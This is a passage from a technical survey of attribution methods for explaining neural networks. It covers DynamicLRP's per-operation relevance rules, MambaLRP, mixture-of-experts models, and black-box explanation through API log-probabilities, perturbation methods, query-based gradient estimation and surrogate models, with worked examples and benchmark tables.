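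LRP can avoid the tables altogether. Marking the queries and keys as constants before calling the fast routine holds the attention weights fixed, so the ordinary backward pass goes only through the values. Apart from the small stabilizer, AttnLRP's rules for an attention head only scale the gradients of the queries, keys and values by fixed amounts, so in principle they can use the same routine.

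Mamba's fast code doesn't produce an attention table either. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues timed the methods on a 130-million-parameter model. Without the fast code, one explanation took 2.16 seconds with rollout, 2.67 with Mamba-Attribution and 0.43 with MambaLRP. With it, MambaLRP took 0.03 seconds. The paper reports no times for the attention-based methods with the fast code, presumably because the code doesn't provide the quantities they need.

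### Rules for operations instead of modules

LRP software usually attaches its rules to modules, the building blocks of a network, such as linear or normalization layers. Zennit, a widely used PyTorch library, and LxT, the software for AttnLRP, both work this way. When a new model contains a new kind of module, even one built from familiar arithmetic, someone has to write a rule for that module or rewrite the model's code to fit the library. According to *Always Keep Your Promises*, even the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 needed manual work.

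The December 2025 version of the paper describes DynamicLRP, a program that attaches rules to 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. People can invent any number of modules, but they build nearly all of them from a small set of operations.

DynamicLRP starts at the output and follows PyTorch's graph of these operations back to the input. It processes an operation only after relevance has arrived from every later operation that used its result. Otherwise, some of the relevance would arrive too late to be passed further back.

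#### Recovering numbers that PyTorch threw away

The recorded graph was made for gradients, and LRP sometimes needs numbers that gradients don't. DynamicLRP's rule for an addition $c = a + b$ is

$$R_a = R_c\,\frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}, \qquad R_b = R_c\,\frac{|b|}{|a|+|b|}$$

The slope of $c$ with respect to each term is always 1, so PyTorch discards $a$ and $b$. DynamicLRP then creates a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, and proceeds as follows.

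1. Continue back through the graph from the addition and note each operation on the way.
2. Stop at an operation whose result PyTorch has saved or can easily recover.
3. Repeat the noted operations in forward order to rebuild the missing number.
4. Apply the addition rule, then carry the relevance back along the noted path to the place where the search stopped.

Suppose the addition was $6 + 2 = 8$ and the 6 came from reshaping a saved tensor. Repeating the reshaping recovers the 6. If the sum has a relevance of 4, the 6 receives 3 and the 2 receives 1.

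If a path contains another addition whose terms are also missing, the program has to resolve that promise before the earlier one. Residual connections can cause a deadlock, where one branch waits for a number on another branch that is itself waiting. DynamicLRP therefore searches ahead and collects the number before propagating any relevance.

The searches are usually short. The graph of ViT-B/16 has 779 operations and needs 224 promises, but the paths of those promises contain only 27 intermediate operations in total. The extra computation is at most about one more forward pass, according to the paper's analysis, but the stored numbers take extra memory.

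The addition rule is somewhat questionable because it splits relevance among terms according to their absolute size, which Bach and colleagues warned against. A term that lowers the sum can therefore get positive relevance. However, the rule avoids the very large relevances that arise when two terms nearly cancel, which is useful in a deep network with many residual connections.

### Does a rule for every operation give a faithful map?

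DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 (99.92 percent) of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 models, including image classifiers, language models, speech models and Mamba. The abstract on the conference page for *Always Keep Your Promises* gives 99.99 percent, which doesn't match these counts.

Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were in Mamba-130m, where coverage was 99.3 percent. All 24 were the same variant of an operation that splits a tensor into pieces, and according to the paper, support would be trivial to add. Mamba-130m has 24 blocks, so each probably contains one of these operations, with no rule for propagating relevance through it. Until support is added, the 99.3 percent figure may overstate how well Mamba is covered.

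Coverage means that the program can run to the end. Whether the map is then faithful is a separate question, which the paper tested on 4 of the 15 models:

| Model | Test | DynamicLRP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Area between removal curves | 1.77 | Zennit 1.69, SmoothGrad 1.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | Area between removal curves | 1.46 | AttnLRP 1.46, Integrated Gradients 0.10 |
| RoBERTa-large | Top token in the model's answer | 97.5% | None |
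| Flan-T5-large | Top token in the model's answer | 98.6% | None |

The tie on ViT-B/16 is expected, because the researchers set DynamicLRP to follow the AttnLRP team's recipe for vision transformers. The tie is good evidence that DynamicLRP carries out the rules correctly. DynamicLRP was also faster than AttnLRP, at 9.7 images a second compared with 6.0, but it used more memory, at 1.6 gigabytes compared with 0.96.

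On VGG16, DynamicLRP's lead depends on how one weighs the two removal orders. SmoothGrad was better at finding the pixels whose removal most degrades the network's output, scoring 2.87 to DynamicLRP's 2.65. DynamicLRP won overall because it was better at finding pixels that could be removed with little effect. The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which of two image collections was used with which network.

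The top token fell inside the labelled correct answer in 93.7 percent of cases for the language model RoBERTa and 95.1 percent for Flan-T5. The table's figures are higher because they use the model's own answer, which is the right standard for an explanation. But this test has no results for other methods on the same models. In Achtibat and colleagues' similar test on the larger Flan-T5-XL, three different methods scored between 0.91 and 0.94, so a high score here doesn't distinguish a good method from a slightly worse one.

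The paper reports no faithfulness test on Mamba. This is a serious gap because the hardest part of explaining Mamba was finding rules that produce good maps. The recurrence consists of multiplications and additions, for which rules have long existed, but the usual rules gave bad maps, so MambaLRP needed a special one.

In the three-token example, splitting the relevance of every product equally between its two factors, as AttnLRP does, can greatly understate token 1's relevance. Token 1's contribution passes through four multiplications, by $\bar B_1$, $\bar A_2$, $\bar A_3$ and $C_3$, and loses half its relevance at each, so only one sixteenth remains.

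| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution with parameters held constant | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Multiplications on the way | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Relevance after equal splits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Token 3 now ranks above token 1. The other 6.65 units go to the parameters and then to the tokens that set them, so the total can still be right. But each further token between an input and the output halves the relevance that travels through the state. After ten more tokens, less than a thousandth of it is left, even if the model carried the information forward perfectly, so a map built this way would make Mamba appear to have almost no memory.

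### Mixtures of experts and hybrid models

Many recent language models send each token through only a few of their feed-forward networks, called experts. A small router chooses the experts and weights their outputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{selected}} g_e(x)\,E_e(x)$$

LRP can divide relevance among the terms of this sum as it does for any other. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small language models represent truth, confirms on two Granite models that the layer's output still adds to the token's old state exactly as in an ordinary transformer. The study's finer analysis, which separates a feed-forward layer's gate from the values it scales, does not work for the layer as a whole, because each expert has its own gate and two inputs may go to different experts.

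The question about attention weights also applies to the weights $g_e$, and AttnLRP's rule for the router made a large difference on Mixtral. But no rule for the weights captures the choice of experts. Suppose the router gives two experts scores of 2.0 and 1.9 and uses only the higher-scoring one. Replacing one word might reverse the order and change the output abruptly, but the backward pass can't take the rejected expert's output into account because the model never ran that expert on the original text.

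*RouterInterp* (2026) directly studies the router's choice of experts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. For each expert, the method estimates which features most affect whether the router selects it, collects texts in which those features and the expert are both active, and describes in words what the expert generally responds to. It doesn't produce a map of one input, though the description could help a user judge whether a change of expert is likely to matter.

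Hybrid models alternate attention layers with layers that keep a running state. Rollout is awkward for them because the two kinds of layer produce tables with different scales. An attention row sums to one, so adding the identity matrix gives the token's old state half of the total. The last row of the Mamba example sums to 3.4, so the old state gets only $1/4.4$, or 23 percent. The difference comes from the scale of the tables and needn't reflect how much each layer changes the token.

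LRP suits hybrids better because relevance is a share of the output score in both kinds of layer. One could use MambaLRP's rules for the recurrent layers and either AttnLRP or fixed attention weights for the attention layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rules to carry over to other models with similar components, but they tested only pure Mamba models. One would need to run a perturbation test on the hybrid itself before relying on the combination, because whether AttnLRP or fixed attention weights work better depends on the family of transformers.

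## What can be explained when only a model's outputs can be seen?

Adapting a method to a new architecture requires the model itself, but companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights on their own servers. The customer sends an input and gets back an output. Grad-CAM needs a layer's feature maps and the gradients at that layer, and attention-based relevance propagation needs the attention matrices and their gradients. The output contains none of these values, and nobody can infer them from it because very different internal values can produce the same output.

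Three substitutes remain when a model's gradients and attention weights can't be seen. One can alter the input and record how the output changes, estimate gradients from many outputs, or run a white-box method on a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the first.

### What commercial interfaces return

Commercial language models return text and a count of the tokens used. Some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its output tokens. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide, describes an option that returns them for each output token and a few of the most likely alternatives. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, says that newer reasoning models in particular may not support every option.

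Customers can use Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's software, but the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty. According to the English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service silently ignores most unsupported options, so a program that asks for log-probabilities may receive neither the numbers nor an error message. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) could run their experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but could not include the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither gives users log-probabilities.

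Log-probabilities are valuable because the difference between two of them equals the difference between two logits. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a constant that depends on the whole vocabulary, and the constant cancels:

$$\log P_{\text{yes}} - \log P_{\text{no}} = (S_{\text{yes}} - C) - (S_{\text{no}} - C) = S_{\text{yes}} - S_{\text{no}}$$

Suppose a model answers a question about a passage, and the interface returns log-probabilities of −0.05 for "yes" and −3.05 for "no". The logits remain unknown, but the logit for "yes" must be 3 higher than the logit for "no". If the user deletes a sentence and the log-probabilities become −0.7 and −0.9, the difference has fallen to 0.2, so the sentence contributed 2.8 to it. This works only if both tokens are on the short list that the interface returns. Chlenski and colleagues therefore restricted their tests to questions with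 a few fixed answers, and they expect many more missing values when a model writes freely.

Without log-probabilities, the user can estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but the estimate is crude. If the true probability is one half, 100 repetitions give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the user needs that many repetitions for every altered input. For written answers, *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that needs fewer repetitions. It converts the original answer and the new one into vectors with a small language model and computes their similarity. A small drop in similarity may reflect only a change in wording, so this score is less direct evidence of why the model gave its answer than a logit is.

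### Covering parts of the input

Occlusion slides a grey or black square across the image and records how much the class score drops at each position. The text version, leave-one-out, removes one word or sentence at a time. Both methods give low scores to parts that can replace each other.

RISE hides many parts at once, at random. It creates small random grids of visible and hidden cells, enlarges them to the size of the image and runs the model on each masked image. The map is a weighted average of the masks:

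$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ masks, with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average share of the image left visible, and $f$ is the model's output for the class. Each pixel's score is in effect the average output over the masked images in which that pixel was visible.

LIME also hides random combinations of parts, but it first groups similar neighbouring pixels into regions. It then fits a linear model to the outputs:

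$$f(z) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The number $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if not, and the weight $w_i$ is the region's score. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, object that the boundaries between regions tend to fall along edges, which image classifiers rely on heavily. An important edge may then be split between two regions or grouped with many irrelevant pixels.

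Shapley-value sampling comes from the rule in economics that adds inputs one at a time and averages over every order. Even 20 parts have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, so the method draws $K$ of them at random. The score of part $i$ is its average effect at the moment it appears:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[f\big(B_i^k \cup \{i\}\big) - f\big(B_i^k\big)\Big]$$

$B_i^k$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in the $k$-th order. Within one order, each step starts from the output of the previous step, so the effects add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and empty inputs. Using more orders makes the division among the parts more accurate without changing the total. Kernel SHAP, a popular alternative, estimates the same values by fitting a weighted linear regression.

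A small example shows how the four methods differ. Suppose a classifier's score for a bird is 0 when its head and tail are both hidden, 0.8 when only the head is visible, 0.6 when only the tail is visible, and 0.9 when both are visible. Here, RISE and LIME each use all four combinations once, and LIME weights them equally.

| Method | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| RISE | 0.85 | 0.75 |
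| LIME | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.35 |

All four methods rank the head first, but the proportions vary greatly. Occlusion's scores are low because either part alone is almost enough. The RISE scores look nearly equal because both include 0.575, the average output over all four images, which even a patch of sky with no effect would receive. Subtracting this leaves 0.275 for the head and 0.175 for the tail, exactly half their LIME scores. LIME and Shapley values agree here because there are only two parts, but they usually differ when there are more.

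In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, perturbation methods worked on EfficientViT-B2, where Grad-CAM failed. LIME had a pointing score of 0.90, occlusion 0.88 and RISE 0.78, compared with 0.55 for Grad-CAM and about 0.6 for a random point. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM scored highest at 0.93, and the other three scored between 0.73 and 0.87.

LIME's maps were also unstable. Slightly altering the images changed LIME's maps by an average of 1.3 to 3.2, depending on the network, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for RISE, possibly because a small change in an image can move the borders of LIME's regions. Like other removal tests, all of these methods can mislead because the model may respond to the hole instead of to what is missing.

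### What an explanation costs

Nishankar and colleagues timed the methods on one graphics processor, averaging over their eight networks and 1,000 images. A remote user cares more about the number of queries, because the provider charges for them. The benchmark doesn't report how many masks or samples each method used, so the last column below gives query counts calculated from settings in other studies.

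| Method | Time per image | Queries for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 ms | Not possible through queries |
| RISE | 670 ms | 5,000 (Cai and Wunder) |
| LIME | 1,488 ms | 1,000 (Liu and colleagues, on text) to 5,000 (Cai and Wunder) |
| Occlusion | 11,011 ms | 197 with separate 16-pixel squares, 730 if the square moves 8 pixels at a time |
| Shapley-value sampling | Not timed | 952 for 20 parts and 50 orders |

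In one set of timings, RISE took 25 times as long as Grad-CAM, LIME 56 times as long and occlusion more than 400 times as long. Small differences in such timings mean little. SmoothGrad took 20.9 milliseconds and the plain gradient 31.9, although SmoothGrad computes many gradients and the plain method only one. The large differences are more trustworthy, but they depend on how finely one covers the image and how many masked copies the processor handles at once.

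Occlusion is the slowest method in the benchmark, but it can require the fewest queries to a remote model. With separate 16-pixel squares, a 224 by 224 image takes 197 queries, one for the original and one for each of 196 masked copies. Moving the same square one pixel at a time gives finer detail but takes more than 43,000 queries. RISE and LIME let the user choose the number of queries, and fewer queries make the map noisier.

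For text, the number of queries depends mostly on the size of the parts deleted. In the yes-or-no questions that Chlenski and colleagues used, the passage and instructions together averaged about 8 sentences, or about 146 words. Deleting each sentence in turn therefore takes about 9 queries per question, and deleting each word takes about 147.

Liu and colleagues estimate that explaining 50 prompts with LIME, at 1,000 queries each, would cost more than $100 with GPT-4o, or about $2 per explanation. At the same price per query, 5,000 queries would cost about $10, and the nine queries for a sentence-level explanation would cost about two cents. The coarser explanation is enough for many practical questions, such as which paragraph of a document led to an answer.

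### Estimating gradients from queries

One can also recover gradients without seeing inside the model. Changing the input numbers one at a time takes too many queries, so gradient estimation changes all of them at once, by adding random noise $\varepsilon$, and gives each pixel credit according to whether the score was high when the noise had raised that pixel. With normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate is

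$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\sigma^2}$$

For the function $f(x) = 3x$ at $x = 1$, noise of +0.5 in one query and −0.5 in the other gives $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and outputs of 4.5 and 1.5. The two terms are $4.5 \times 0.5 / 0.25 = 9$ and $1.5 \times (-0.5) / 0.25 = -3$, and their average is 3, the correct slope. Using each noise pattern with both signs cancels the part of the output that the noise doesn't affect.

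Each query mixes the effects of all the pixels, so separating these effects takes many queries when the image has many pixels. The gradient estimate also approaches the average slope over noisy copies of the image instead of the slope at the image itself. SmoothGrad computes the same average, except that it uses absolute values, so raw gradient estimation has the same problem with saturation.

Cai and Wunder therefore combine the estimate with Integrated Gradients in a method called GEEX. Every query uses a fresh noise pattern and a random point on the line from the baseline $x'$ to the image:

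$$M(x) = (x - x') \odot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x' + \alpha_i(x - x') + \varepsilon_i\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A simpler version would pick a few points on the line and estimate the full gradient at each, but then the user would have to decide how to divide the queries between points. Spreading the queries over the whole line avoids this choice and combines information from neighbouring points.

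Cai and Wunder prove that, given enough queries, the scores add up to the change in the model's output from baseline to image. With noise of a fixed size, they actually add up to the change in the output averaged over the noise, which is the same for a linear model and close when the noise is small. The tests on images of handwritten digits and clothing used $\sigma = 1.0$, which is large for pixel values that are mostly near black or white, so the totals there may differ noticeably from the change in the model's own output.

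In the tests, GEEX, RISE and LIME each used 5,000 queries per image. The two small networks classified 28 by 28 pixel pictures of digits and clothing, and Inception v3 classified 299 by 299 pixel photographs. The score is the average relative drop in the model's confidence as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-ranked, so higher is better. The test replaced removed pixels with zeros in the small pictures, and with either a blurred copy of the picture or random values in the photographs.

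| Method | Digits | Clothing | Photographs, blurred fill | Photographs, random fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (white-box) | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| SmoothGrad (white-box) | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Random order | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

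Among the methods that need only outputs, GEEX scores best in every column, and on the small pictures it slightly beats Integrated Gradients. It falls behind Integrated Gradients on photographs, as might be expected with only 5,000 queries for 268,203 input numbers. Its score approached that of Integrated Gradients as the number of queries grew.

The blurred fill somewhat favours GEEX and Integrated Gradients. Both used the same blurred copy as their baseline and multiply by the difference between image and baseline, so they tend to give the highest ranks to the pixels that this test changes most. With random fill, GEEX's lead over LIME shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02.

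For photographs, Cai and Wunder also blurred the noise patterns so that neighbouring pixels change together. A query is then more likely to disturb a whole local pattern, such as an edge. The formula assumes independent noise, so blurring makes it inexact, which they accept in return for more useful maps.

GEEX is hard to use on many commercial services. It needs inputs that can take small numerical changes, but a language model behind an interface accepts only text. Ordinary image files can't store values below black or above white, so the service or the file format would cut off part of the noise GEEX adds. GEEX also needs a numerical output, and some services return only a label or a sentence.

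### Running a white-box method on a surrogate

The third substitute avoids all these queries. Someone who wants a Grad-CAM map for a closed image classifier could take an open classifier that gives the same answers, compute the map for that one and present it as an explanation of the closed one. This assumes that models with the same outputs have the same maps.

An attribution method that meets this assumption is implementation invariant, meaning that it gives identical maps for any two networks that produce the same output for every input, however differently they are built. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients have this property, but Grad-CAM does not. Perturbation methods also have it, apart from random variation, because they use only outputs.

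Two networks could each have a last convolutional layer with one channel and two locations, left and right. Both compute the same quantity from the image, which is 3 for a particular photograph. The first network stores this quantity at the left location and the second at the right, and each network's classifier uses only the location where the quantity is stored.

| | Feature map | Classifier weights | Score | Grad-CAM map |
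|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | (1.5, 0) |
| Second network | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 1.5) |

The average slope is one half in both cases. The two networks give the same score for every image, yet Grad-CAM marks opposite sides, as would HiResCAM, with maps of (3, 0) and (0, 3). Real maps rarely differ this much, because convolutional networks normally keep evidence near the place it came from. But a layer that combines information from a large part of the image can move it around, as vision transformers do when they store facts about the whole picture in a patch of sky. A copy that reproduces a model's outputs perfectly can therefore still give the wrong Grad-CAM map.

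#### What a surrogate has to share

For Grad-CAM, the surrogate's feature maps at the chosen layer must hold the same evidence in the same places as the target's, and the rest of the network must use them in the same way. The order of the channels doesn't matter, because the method adds them up. For attention-based relevance propagation, the surrogate's attention matrices and their gradients must correspond to the target's. The target's outputs cannot confirm any of this. These matches are most reasonable to assume when the closed model is a lightly modified version of a known open one.

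Methods with implementation invariance don't require the surrogate to share the target's internals, but the two models must agree on more than the original input. LIME gives the right map on a surrogate if both models respond alike to the altered inputs that LIME uses. A plain gradient requires their slopes to match, which close agreement between outputs does not ensure. If the target computes $f(x)$ and the surrogate computes $f(x) + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by as much as 10.

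### How well do surrogates agree with their targets?

Chlenski and colleagues measured this on eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, they recorded how much higher "yes" scored than "no", then deleted each sentence in turn and recorded how the difference changed. This gave 27,516 changes per model. They compared the models in pairs using $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The table gives the median over the pairs.

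| Prompts and parts removed | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, sentences | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| All prompts, words | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Correct answer "yes", sentences | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "no", sentences | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "yes", both models right, sentences | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer "no", both models right, sentences | 0.20 | 0.51 |

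In the first two rows, models agree much more on answers than on the reasons for them. The other rows weaken this contrast. Much of the agreement on answers arises because both models answer "yes" to some questions and "no" to others, and it shrinks within each kind of question. The agreement on sentences hardly changes, so its level of 0.45 is a more solid finding than the contrast. This is real but partial agreement, since shuffling the attributions gave a floor of 0.175 and repeating the measurement gave a ceiling of at least 0.91.

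The pairs also varied widely, from 0.03 to 0.83. The highest figure was for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of one design, which fits the idea that a closely related model makes the best surrogate. The median between open and closed models was 0.40, and the maximum was 0.56. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, was a poor match for all the others, including the larger models in its family.

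A surrogate's average success rate can hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues measured how often a surrogate, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, picked the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o. It succeeded 82 percent of the time in the third of the prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support, and 47 percent of the time in the rest. Chance would give 29 percent on the strong-support prompts, but choosing a sentence by word overlap alone gave 63 percent, so much of the surrogate's success on those prompts required no knowledge of GPT-4o. The success rate was no higher on the prompts where the surrogate was most confident in its answer.

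#### Agreement between attention maps

Attention gives a misleading impression of how good a surrogate is. Between pairs of open models, average attention to the parts of the prompt had a median $r^2$ of 0.90, and attention rollout had 0.86. Yet average attention in one model accounted for only about 0.2 percent of the variation in another model's removal effects, and rollout for about 0.3 percent. Shared attention sinks may explain part of this. Finding that several open models attend to the same words is therefore almost no evidence that a closed model relies on those words.

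These experiments did not include Grad-CAM or any version of LRP on the surrogates, so they don't show whether an AttnLRP map from an open model predicts removal effects in a closed one better than attention does. If an interface returns log-probabilities, the user can measure removal effects directly, without a surrogate.

#### Small models in place of expensive ones

Liu and colleagues report much more encouraging results. They explained larger models, including GPT-4o, by applying LIME and Kernel SHAP to models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. For each task, the user first compares explanations from both models on up to 50 examples and continues only if a statistical test shows that the small model's are at least 90 percent as good. The user then takes explanations from the small model for inputs on which the two models give the same answer, and from the larger model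 for the rest.

Explanations from Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were more than 90 percent as good as GPT-4o's own. When a small model passed the first check, that verdict was correct in 98.9 percent of cases. Using a small model through a paid interface cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o with LIME by a factor of 8.7 on average for film sentences, but only by a factor of 3.4 for exam questions. Difficult questions produce more disagreements, and after each one the user has to return to the expensive model.

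The results seem to conflict with those of Chlenski and colleagues, but "good" has a different meaning here. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a simple model, and Liu and colleagues measured how accurately that simple model predicts the target's outputs on altered inputs. Two explanations can do this equally well and still disagree about what matters. Suppose a sentence contains the words "funny" and "moving", and an explanation predicts a positive verdict when the total is above zero:

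| Visible words | First explanation: −0.5, funny 3, moving 1 | Second explanation: −0.5, funny 1, moving 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5, negative | −0.5, negative |
| "Funny" | 2.5, positive | 0.5, positive |
| "Moving" | 0.5, positive | 2.5, positive |
| Both | 3.5, positive | 3.5, positive |

The two explanations agree on every verdict but rank the words in opposite orders, so a score of 90 percent on this measure doesn't mean that 90 percent of the map is right. Using only inputs with matching answers also helps. Chlenski and colleagues likewise found better agreement on sentences that both models got right.

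A surrogate can still be useful if the task doesn't depend on the exact ranking. Liu and colleagues used Kernel SHAP maps from a small Qwen model to decide which worked examples to drop from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90 percent of its performance. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, they could drop 70.1 percent of the examples, compared with 75.5 percent using GPT-4o's own maps and 58.8 percent when dropping them at random. In another test, they added misleading examples until GPT-4o's accuracy at judging film sentences fell below 80 percent. Removing the examples marked as harmful in the small model's map raised accuracy to 94.0 percent, compared with 94.2 percent using GPT-4o's own map and 87.1 percent with random deletion.

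These tests measure GPT-4o's performance after the change, so they don't rely on the maps being faithful. Anyone with access to the target can check a single explanation in the same way. If the surrogate's map marks one sentence as decisive, they can delete it and run the target again, which takes one or two queries. Neither study covers image classifiers, and both used models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of surrogates.

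### Trained explainers

Another way to save computation is to train a separate network to produce the explanations. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a 181-million-parameter model to score the sentences in a much larger model's prompt. The larger models are GPT-4o-mini and two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), which the paper treats as closed. It compares this approach with others, including asking a language model to rate the sentences itself. Such a rating takes little computation, but it is generated text and need not describe how the model reached its answer.

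Some fast trained explainers need access to a model's internal layers. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) trains a small attention network to explain an image classifier whose own weights stay fixed. L-CAM, an earlier method of this type, used only the last convolutional layer and did not work on vision transformers. T-TAME takes feature maps from several layers, processes each in its own branch and merges the results into one map per class. The paper tests the method on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

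Once trained, T-TAME explains an image in a single forward pass, whereas RISE and Score-CAM need hundreds or thousands. But it takes the model's feature maps as input, both in training and when explaining an image, so it requires white-box access, as Grad-CAM does. Training it on an open surrogate would let it produce maps for the surrogate quickly, but it would still be uncertain whether those maps apply to the closed model.
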